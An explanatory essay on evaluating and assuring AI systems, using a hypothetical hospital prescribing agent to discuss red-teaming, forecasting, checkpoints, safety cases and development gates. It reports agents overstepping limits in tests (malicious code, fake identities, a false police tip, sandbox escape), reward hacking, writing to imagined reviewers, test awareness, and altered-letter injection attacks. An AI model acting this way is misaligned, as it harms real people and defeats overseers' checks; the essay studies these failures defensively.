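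The mock-up can't show which mistakes a model would make, or how often, because the red team chose the mistakes. It also can't produce 2,000 drafts a day, because a pharmacist has to type them. Clinicians who know they are in a trial will probably be more careful than usual, and a few afternoons are too short for them to get used to an agent that is nearly always right. Bad results are therefore more likely than good ones to hold in real use. If clinicians miss half the dangerous drafts while researchers are watching, they are unlikely to do better on a night shift in the agent's second year.

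### A prototype on an existing model

In the next stage, the hospital can build a prototype by connecting a commercially available model to invented patient records and a copy of the pharmacy's system. The red team can then attack the prototype and see what mistakes it makes. The team could try thousands of attacks, so it needs a way to choose among them.

In the approach described in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a team starts with the decision the test is meant to inform. The team then describes the threat, turns it into a specific scenario, identifies the ability that would make the critical difference, and sets the level at which that ability becomes dangerous.

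In one example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about developers who work there and already know the network, so there is little point in testing whether the AI can research it from outside. The critical ability is moving between computers inside the network, and the threshold is doing so in a way that standard security software would probably miss.

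Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they are designing the test, because a dispute is far more damaging after the results are known. A good threshold is also fairly easy to measure and closely tied to the threat.

The hospital is deciding whether the agent may place orders itself. One threat is a false instruction in a document. In one specific scenario, a patient alters a referral letter to get opioids. The critical behaviour is that the agent follows the letter when it contradicts the patient's record. The hospital could agree in advance to reject the direct design if any of 500 altered letters leads to an opioid order that the record doesn't support.

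Testers can also base tests on misbehaviour that researchers have already seen. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. It wanted to give abstract threats a concrete form that other testers could measure. The hospital could likewise count how often its agent edits an allergy entry to get an order accepted.

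Gekker and colleagues also warn that a model may solve a test from memory if the test was in its training data. The hospital should therefore write new patient cases instead of copying them from textbooks, or the agent may look better than it is.

Red-teaming a prototype reveals the failures of one model with one set of instructions and tools. A replacement model may not share those failures, and may have others. A finding that nothing outside the model stopped the failure carries over best.

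### Smaller and earlier models

The developer of a frontier model can test the previous generation, or a smaller model trained in the same way as the planned one, because it can't buy a model with the same abilities. If the smaller model learns to cheat on a training task, the task probably has a flaw that the larger model could exploit too. A task may still have a flaw that the larger model could find even if the smaller one doesn't cheat on it.

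Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stand-in model that the company made bad on purpose. Researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, to train the model on 80 real training environments where it could earn the reward without doing the task properly. In simulated cybersecurity incidents, the model then tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less.

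The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause much worse behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show how much harm a few flawed environments would do among many sound ones, the usual mix in a real training run.

### Forecasting from smaller models

Smaller models are also useful for forecasting. During most of its early training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it does so. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute, the amount of calculation used in training, goes up. Researchers often fit the formula

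*L* = *F* + *A* × *C*⁻ᵇ,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and *F* is a floor that no amount of compute would get below. *A* and *b* come from the small models.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and gets losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.24, which is 0.6 times as much. If this ratio holds, the next two tenfold increases will lower the loss by 0.144 and 0.086, so a model with 10,000 units should have a loss of about 2.13. In the formula, *F* is 2.00, *A* is 1.00 and *b* is about 0.22. The forecast is fairly robust, since an error of 0.01 in the third measurement would change it by only about 0.03.

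OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It also predicted GPT-4's score on a subset of programming problems. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on one reasoning test where earlier models had done worse as they grew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used compute to predict the model's loss on correct answers, then used that loss to predict its score on school science questions. The forecast slightly underestimated the final model's score.

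Forecasts of practical abilities have had larger errors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measured tasks by how long they take skilled people. The task length at which the best models succeeded in half of attempts had doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes for a model released in February 2025. Extending that trend to November gives about two hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The uncertainty range ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so the trend might still have been right. The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts described earlier were also too low. These are only a few cases, but underestimates are more dangerous for a safety team than overestimates.

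Dangerous abilities are harder to predict than loss partly because loss is an average over a huge amount of text. If one word in 100,000 concerns a dangerous technique, a model can learn a great deal about the technique with little change in its average loss. Cutting its loss on those words from 4 to 1 lowers the average by only 0.00003.

Many harmful tasks require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps in about 1 attempt in 87. At 95 per cent it succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent in 82 per cent. If only complete successes count, small models may all score zero, leaving the developer with no trend to extrapolate to larger models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in measured ability come from this kind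 of all-or-nothing scoring. Developers should also count completed steps, which gives a smoother curve, but they still have to judge how many steps are enough to cause harm.

Later training and better tools can also add abilities that the original curve didn't cover. A forecast is therefore useful for deciding when to start testing for a dangerous ability, with a generous margin, but is a poor reason to skip the test.

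### Checkpoints during training

A checkpoint is the closest thing to the final model that a developer can test before training ends, and the developer can return to it if later training goes wrong. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. In April it froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

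Without a checkpoint, the company could have tried to train the habits out of the model. That might have worked, or it might have taught it to avoid only the signs researchers were looking for.

A checkpoint's abilities usually carry over to the final model, because later training tends to add to them. Its willingness to use them is less stable. A checkpoint that has had no safety training may answer a request that the finished model refuses, and some checkpoints refuse tasks that the finished model will do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including a pre-release snapshot, and found no confirmed sabotage but frequent refusals. A developer might well train a model to refuse less before releasing it. The sabotage tests would then need repeating, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

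### When the test causes the harm

Testing an unfinished system gives it a chance to do harm, often with its usual protections switched off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI had learned this from one of its own tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure their full ability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious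 code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The team then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had set up some runs wrongly, so the task seemed impossible without going out of bounds, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. These mistakes only partly explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

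AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

Anthropic had separately found that Claude models gained access to real systems during an outside partner's tests. It now asks partners who test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check that each task is solvable, and stop any run that goes out of bounds. It also wants partners to tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no connection. A model that finds a connection after being told there is none may conclude that the real websites it sees are part of the simulation.

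On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. One form was a police tip line, a case covered in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic judged the impact of all these actions minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September after an incident of its own.

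The hospital's prototype could do harm with far less skill. If someone connects it to the real pharmacy to make a trial more realistic, its mistakes become real orders. The containment has to work even if the agent ignores every instruction, so the prototype should have only invented patients and a simulated pharmacy system that can't place real orders. Someone with the power to stop the trial should watch each run. Before the trial, the team should test the containment by trying to send a harmless message out of the test environment.

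### When a test finds nothing

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a single success at a task, such as finding a software flaw, sets a lower bound on a model's abilities. A failed attempt sets no upper bound, because a better prompt, another tool or more time might have changed the result.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs, about one in five. If such actions were equally likely in every run, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 30% chance of seeing none.

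Existing records sometimes contain misbehaviour that nobody has found. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

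A useful report of a test that found no failures therefore describes the effort behind it. The hospital can judge the claim that "the agent resists altered letters" only if it also knows, for example, that two testers with full knowledge of the prompt spent three days altering letters and got no opioid order. Even a long run of trials without a failure supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, as the earlier arithmetic on trials showed.

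### Models that recognise tests

A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less pronounced.

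The attacks seem to matter even if the model thought nobody was real, because a model that too readily decides its surroundings are fake could make the same mistake in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement from training should carry over to real use, whereas one that depends on test awareness may not.

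Testers can make tests harder to recognise. The hospital's agent might notice that every patient has the surname Test and was born on 1 January, so the invented records should be as untidy as real ones. The hospital can also compare how the agent behaves on invented patients with how it behaves when run in the background on real ones, where its orders are not carried out. A clear difference would be a reason to distrust the earlier tests. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, since the agent might have recognised both as trials.

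### Separating faults of the concept from faults of the prototype

Red teams can also focus too narrowly on the flaws of one prototype. Suppose testers find a sentence that makes the agent ignore allergies, and engineers block that sentence. A slightly different sentence may still work. The team will also discard the prototype, and the original sentence may have no effect on the model the hospital finally buys, so the work of blocking it may be wasted.

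A red-team report is more useful if it states whether a fault lies in the concept or only in the prototype. The team can test this by repeating the attack with one part changed, such as using a different model or having a person play the agent. If the fault persists, it probably lies in the concept; if it disappears, it probably lies in the part that changed. Until the team has run this test, it should record the fault as unassigned but treat it as a fault of the concept, so that nobody dismisses it too early.

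The table applies this format to two invented findings from the hospital's approval design.

| Entry | Finding 1: lost rejections | Finding 2: thousandfold dose |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Clinicians rejected urgent drafts with a wrong dose, and some patients had no replacement order an hour later | The agent read micrograms as milligrams |
| Tested on | Mock-up, with a pharmacist playing the agent | Prototype using model A and scanned medication lists |
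| Count | 3 of 12 rejected drafts | 4 of 200 drafts |
| Repeated with one change | Model A as the agent: 4 of 12 | Model B instead of model A: 0 of 200 |
| Fault of the concept | A rejection doesn't record whether the patient still needs a medicine | No check outside the model blocks an impossible dose |
| Fault of the prototype | None found | Model A misreads units on scans |
| Applies to | Any design in which clinicians reject drafts | The missing check: any design in which the agent writes orders. The misreading: model A, and possibly others |
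| Action | Make clinicians choose "change the order" or "no medicine needed", and alert someone if a changed order doesn't follow | Add a maximum-dose check, and test each candidate model on scans |
| Repeat the test when | The approval screen or the rules for rejection change | The model, the scanner or the drug list changes |

In the first finding, the clinicians meant "fix this", but the agent's side understood it as "don't treat". A pharmacist and a language model both made that mistake, so a better model probably wouldn't remove it.

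The second finding needs two entries, one for model A's misreading of units and one for the lack of any check that would stop an impossible dose. If model B misread units as often as model A, it would produce 200 clean drafts in a row less than one time in fifty, so the models probably do differ. But model B could still make the mistake in about one draft in a hundred, and this test could miss it. If the report listed only the misreading, an engineer could replace model A and mark the problem as solved, and the hospital would still have nothing to stop the next impossible dose.

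## Writing an assurance case before there is a design

The hospital's red team can show that clinicians lose track of rejected orders or that a model misreads units, but that doesn't establish whether the agent would be safe enough to use once engineers had fixed these faults. In an assurance case, engineers argue that it would be. They finish the case just before a system enters service, but they can start it while most of the evidence is missing and use it to work out what evidence the project still needs.

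### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence justifies the claim. A large claim usually depends on several smaller ones, so a finished case looks like a tree, with the main claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for goals, reasoning and evidence.

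The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the hospital claims that its agent will not order penicillin for allergic patients, and attaches a report of 500 clean tests. A reader can't tell why 500 is enough, whether the allergies were in the record or only in a scanned letter, or whether anything outside the model would stop a bad order. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found this gap in a published case for frontier AI, which gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the two.

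### Preliminary, interim and operational versions

British military projects have traditionally used three versions of a safety case. Engineers write the preliminary version once they have defined and reviewed the system's requirements, and the interim version after the initial design and the first tests. They write the operational version, the only one that needs complete evidence, just before the system enters service.

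A preliminary case can contain claims that nothing yet supports. For each one, its authors write down what evidence will be needed later, and they list every assumption beside the decision that will test it. Lee and colleagues propose much the same for AI. In their approach, the risk assessment supplies the claims and the required evidence at design time, and the team adds results as they arrive. Setting the requirements early also helps because a team that decides what counts as good evidence after seeing the results will be tempted to choose whatever it already has.

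Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, wrote that teams who leave the case until the end may have to redesign the system or settle for a weak argument about the one they have already built. By then, people have also forgotten why they made some of the decisions. Kelly also complained of cases that become "shelf-ware" once a regulator has approved them. Engineers should keep the operational version up to date until the system goes out of service.

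### A fragment of the hospital's case

Lee and colleagues point out that developers often have to compare an AI system with the people or software already doing the job, because there is no agreed standard of correct behaviour. This weakens the argument, since the existing practice may never have been shown to be safe, but it gives the hospital a usable top claim. In the earlier example, clinicians working without an agent let through 100 dangerous orders a year, so the top claim for the approval design is that it will let through no more than 100 a year on adult wards.

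Three smaller claims support it:

- **Permission:** the agent cannot make an order active.
- **Approval:** clinicians catch at least nine in ten dangerous drafts.
- **Accuracy:** no more than 1 draft in 730 is dangerous.

If the permission claim is true, every draft has to pass a clinician. The agent writes 730,000 drafts a year. If the accuracy claim is also true, at most 1,000 of those are dangerous, and if the approval claim is true as well, at most 100 of the dangerous drafts get past the clinicians.

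| Claim | Support at the preliminary stage | Evidence that must exist later | Decision that will test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The written plan gives the agent no key for signing orders | The pharmacy's system rejects every unsigned order that testers send to a copy of it | How the pharmacy checks orders |
| Approval | An assumption | Clinicians find at least nine in ten planted errors at the end of long shifts | The approval screen and the staffing |
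| Accuracy | None; the claim is open | About 2,200 drafts, judged by pharmacists, with no dangerous error | Which model to buy |

The figure of 2,200 comes from the rule of three, at 95 per cent confidence. A hospital that writes this row before it approaches suppliers can ask them for the evidence, or at least budget for the pharmacists' time.

The claims also affect one another. If the trial shows that clinicians catch only seven in ten dangerous drafts, the top claim holds only if no more than 1 draft in 2,190 is dangerous. The two rates may not be independent. A better model probably makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes may look more plausible. The planted errors should therefore include the kinds of mistake that the chosen model makes. Otherwise, the hospital will multiply the model's rate of dangerous drafts by a miss rate measured on different kinds of mistake.

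This fragment covers only one hazard. The hospital could satisfy it by having clinicians reject every draft, so the full case needs another branch for patients who don't get their medicines in time. It also needs one for deliberate attacks.

### When the design changes

Suppose the hospital's managers decide that approval takes too long and switch to the direct design, in which the agent places orders itself. The permission claim is now false. The approval claim may still be true, in that clinicians would catch nine in ten dangerous drafts if they saw them. But they no longer see the drafts, so the claim no longer supports the assurance case.

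The accuracy claim may also still be true, but it is now too weak. Without approvals, the hospital has to meet the stricter threshold calculated earlier, 1 in 7,300, which takes about 22,000 clean trials. It may be able to count the 2,200 it already has, if it can justify assuming that the agent writes the same orders when it can place them itself.

Changing the model undermines different parts of the assurance case. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may update a model without the system owner having any control over it. The permission claim still holds after an update because it never depended on the model. The accuracy evidence no longer applies, and the clinicians' trial needs to be at least partly repeated because they practised on the old model's mistakes.

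All this is fairly obvious when the case has three claims on one page. In a real project, the result of the clinicians' trial might sit in a slide deck for a year before somebody quotes "nine in ten" to support a design that doesn't involve clinicians.

### Should the argument start at deployment?

Frontier model developers have borrowed safety cases from older industries. Two 2024 papers, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and the other by Marie Buhl and colleagues, shaped how developers use safety cases, and both centre on deployment. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if deployed in a particular setting. They describe four ways to argue this: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or trustworthy AI advisers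 judge it safe.

Feakins and colleagues object that a case of this kind presents a model as safe because its developer looked for problems at the end and didn't find any. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that bird-strike tests are only one step among many. For a frontier model, the earlier decisions might include removing material on chemical and biological weapons from the training data. Before any development, managers might also have to decide whether to pursue a new architecture that performs better but reasons in a way people can't read.

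Their comparison with aerospace is only partly convincing. An engine maker knows how blade thickness affects strength, while an AI developer knows much less about how a training choice will affect a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues describe the abilities of such models as something developers discover after training. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine, and the assurance case has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this, since they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

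Feakins and colleagues are more convincing about when a case should begin. Some of the worst recent behaviour has come from models under test or in training. The agents that attacked real targets in July, for example, did so during an AISI evaluation with filters switched off. A case that starts with the decision to deploy starts too late to cover such behaviour. Clymer and colleagues noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this still treats connected stages as separate.

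The same worry explains why they criticise the "pretraining safety case", which Hilton and colleagues, another group working on frontier AI, had proposed as a separate component. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The team writing the pretraining case might accept some dangerous material in the data because it expects later training to teach the model to refuse requests about it. The team writing the deployment case might accept that clever users can sometimes get round the refusals because it believes somebody removed the dangerous material. Each case looks reasonable alone, but together they leave nobody responsible for the hazard.

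But a developer has to decide whether to start pretraining without evidence from later stages, and it needs some argument for that decision. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, suggests that companies commit to making safety cases at several milestones in development and deployment, and base their safety measures on what those cases contain. The older practice of writing preliminary, interim and operational versions of a safety case would meet most of the objection. The developer would keep one case with one top claim, and the version written before pretraining would list "later training will teach refusal" as an assumption that someone must test. Whoever wrote the next version would inherit that entry and couldn't assume the opposite without saying so.

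### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has moved towards writing safety cases before and during training. In August 2026, it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. On 28 September, while its most capable training was paused, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

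Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details. The documentation should cover three technical layers:

- **Alignment training.** People and automated tools review the training data. AI agents look for flawed environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and researchers track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
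- **Containment.** Engineers harden both the sandbox and the research systems around it, and red teams keep attacking them. The developer stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Before a training run begins, a developer can turn these layers into claims that training won't reward bad behaviour, that a model that behaves badly can't get out, and that somebody will notice in time if it tries. Some of the evidence can exist by then, such as the results of attacks on an empty sandbox. The assurance case has to leave open how the new model will behave.

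Under the guidelines, the developer should also be ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese summary, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers. This matters for the dispute over separate cases because one model's faults can pass into another model's training.

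Someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk independently, and write a dissent report, and the training team has to respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

OpenAI was still implementing these guidelines when it published them, so they are better evidence of what it thinks a case should contain than of what any run has satisfied. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped its safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

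### The claims in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic has published more of an argument, beginning with a practice run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. That is close to a preliminary case because it covers models that didn't exist yet, but it is useful only if people can check whether a new model falls within the scope.

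Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that the company uses internally and doesn't plan to release. The part on misalignment contains eight numbered claims. Misalignment here roughly means processing that could influence a model's output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or contrary to the company's rules for the model. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

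| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably can't do much in secret |
| 2 | Known misalignment has a low expected harm |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe, context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found has a low expected harm |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or hidden context-dependent misalignment |
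| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from hidden pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The company has considered enough ways for harm to happen |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low |

Claims 2 to 6 fit into a calculation much like the hospital's. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it exists by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Most of the values are words such as "low" and "somewhat likely".

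Much of the argument depends on Claim 1. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims would also fail if the models could act in secret. Mowshowitz also asks whether the company would notice misbehaviour, given that it found the incidents in its cybersecurity tests only through a large search afterwards. Those incidents show that evidence in a transcript is of no use until someone reads it, but not that a model can hide, since nobody had been looking.

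Claim 7 has a different weakness. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company or poisoning its successors' training data, and argues that the risk from each is low. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic chose the pathways and then prepared for them, so its success against those eight is little evidence that it would handle one it did not list.

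For Model 2, Anthropic also had to make a case before its own staff could use the model widely. Mowshowitz describes a review that was much shorter than usual, with most or all of the evidence coming from older checkpoints. Anthropic therefore began with limited use where controls were better. This resembles an interim case, and it shows that "deployment" can begin well before public release.

Anthropic also changed its conclusions. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Its argument pointed to "very low", but it chose the higher rating because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Separately, in the part on chemical and biological weapons, it decided that its February rating of "very low" should already have been "low". (It also rewrote some of its risk thresholds, which is a different kind of change.)

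*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that the August report disclosed in the same part. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged messages. About 50,000 people had access. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from its own teams or deliberate red-teaming.

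A safety case that relies on filters has to assume that the filters are running. Anyone can test this in a few minutes by sending a forbidden request through each route into the model. A preliminary case is a good place to write down such assumptions, even if they seem trivial, because whoever builds the next route can then see that the route needs a test.

### Cases that confirm a decision

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had completed the aircraft's safety case only the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review of 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case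 as paperwork. The main contractor had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

A preliminary assurance case normally contains open claims. They were a scandal in the Nimrod's safety case because the aircraft was already carrying people and the case was supposed to be complete. A team that writes its case early must therefore keep open claims visible and make sure nobody can mistake "further work needed" for an answer.

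Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related complaint about frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make developers reason worse, and he wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to have developers collect evidence about risk throughout development. They blame the problem on cases written at the end to approve an existing system. This is a fair defence of the method as its advocates intend it, but the Nimrod's engineers produced a bad safety case even though their industry had decades of experience with the method.

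Starting early helps somewhat, because a team has less to defend when it has built nothing, but it doesn't remove the pressure if managers have already promised the project to their board. Leveson has proposed that engineers instead try to show that a system is unsafe, and Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. OpenAI's dissent report is a milder version of this approach, and is probably useful if its author has enough time and access to find problems.

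Outside reviewers can help too, depending on what they see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) drew on an unredacted report and other materials. It found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, drew only on Anthropic's internal version of that report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the finished argument can find gaps in its reasoning, but not evidence that was left out.

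### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Safety cases are widely used, but their wide use does not show that they prevent accidents. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in Goal Structuring Notation. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on the subject offered opinions or instructions, with no data on whether safety cases worked.

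Such data would be hard to get. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators also changed their equipment, management and inspections in the following years, so a fall in accidents could have many causes. Serious accidents are also rare enough that one company could go decades without any, however good or bad its safety cases were.

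Advocates can reply that much of the benefit comes from writing the case. By writing out its three claims, the hospital learned that the top claim needs a measured catch rate, and that it can't get an accuracy figure until it picks a model. That is worth knowing even if no regulator reads the document. The reply is reasonable for a case of a few pages, but a case of several hundred pages takes time that engineers could have spent fixing hazards, so there should be better evidence that writing one helps.

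### Confidence in the whole argument

Even if every claim has some support, it is hard to say how far to trust the conclusion. Suppose reviewers give each of the hospital's three claims a 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all three are true, as the argument requires, is then between 85 and 95 per cent, depending on how their errors overlap. With ten such claims, the range is from 50 to 95 per cent.

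By contrast, several lines of evidence for the same claim should increase confidence, but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic supports its third claim with four arguments, which it labels "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them into "very unlikely". If four independent checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, all four would miss it one time in 10,000. But if there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model can act in secret and fool every check, all four would miss it at least one time in 20, or 500 times as often. This is why it matters so much whether Anthropic's first claim is true.

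Researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole case, but in 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods and showed that they could give implausible results. Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but readers may understand them differently. Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low" and "low", so the final rating is partly intuitive. Still, Anthropic sensibly chose a higher risk rating than its argument supported, to allow for the argument itself being wrong, a possibility that no single claim in the case covers.

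A team can also ask which doubt would do the most damage if it proved true and is the easiest to settle. For the hospital, that is the doubt about the clinicians claim, because the hospital can run the trial with planted errors on a mock-up before it buys a model.

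## Setting gates between stages of development

Before it buys a model, the hospital should find out how many dangerous drafts its clinicians catch, but so far nothing prevents a manager from signing the contract first. With a gate, the hospital's leaders would agree in advance that nobody may sign until the trial with planted errors has produced a good enough result.

A gate needs an approval that someone can still withhold, in this case the hospital's signature. It also needs a list of evidence, criteria written before anyone sees the results, and a named person who decides, ideally someone who won't be blamed if the project is late. Finally, it needs a rule for missing evidence, because otherwise a team could pass the gate by skipping the test. For example, if the wards were too short of staff to run the trial, the hospital doesn't sign.

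### Products and weapons

Robert Cooper, a Canadian management scholar who studied why new products fail, popularised the use of gates in a 1990 article on stage-gate systems. He divided product development into stages, with a gate before each one. At each gate, the team presents specified results, and senior managers compare them with the gate's criteria and decide whether to continue, stop, wait, or have the team redo the stage. Each stage usually costs more than the last, so the company commits its money in steps as it learns more.

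Some of Cooper's criteria are compulsory, and failing any one of them stops the project. Managers score the others and add up the points. Safety criteria belong in the compulsory group, because otherwise a large expected saving could outweigh a lethal fault in the total.

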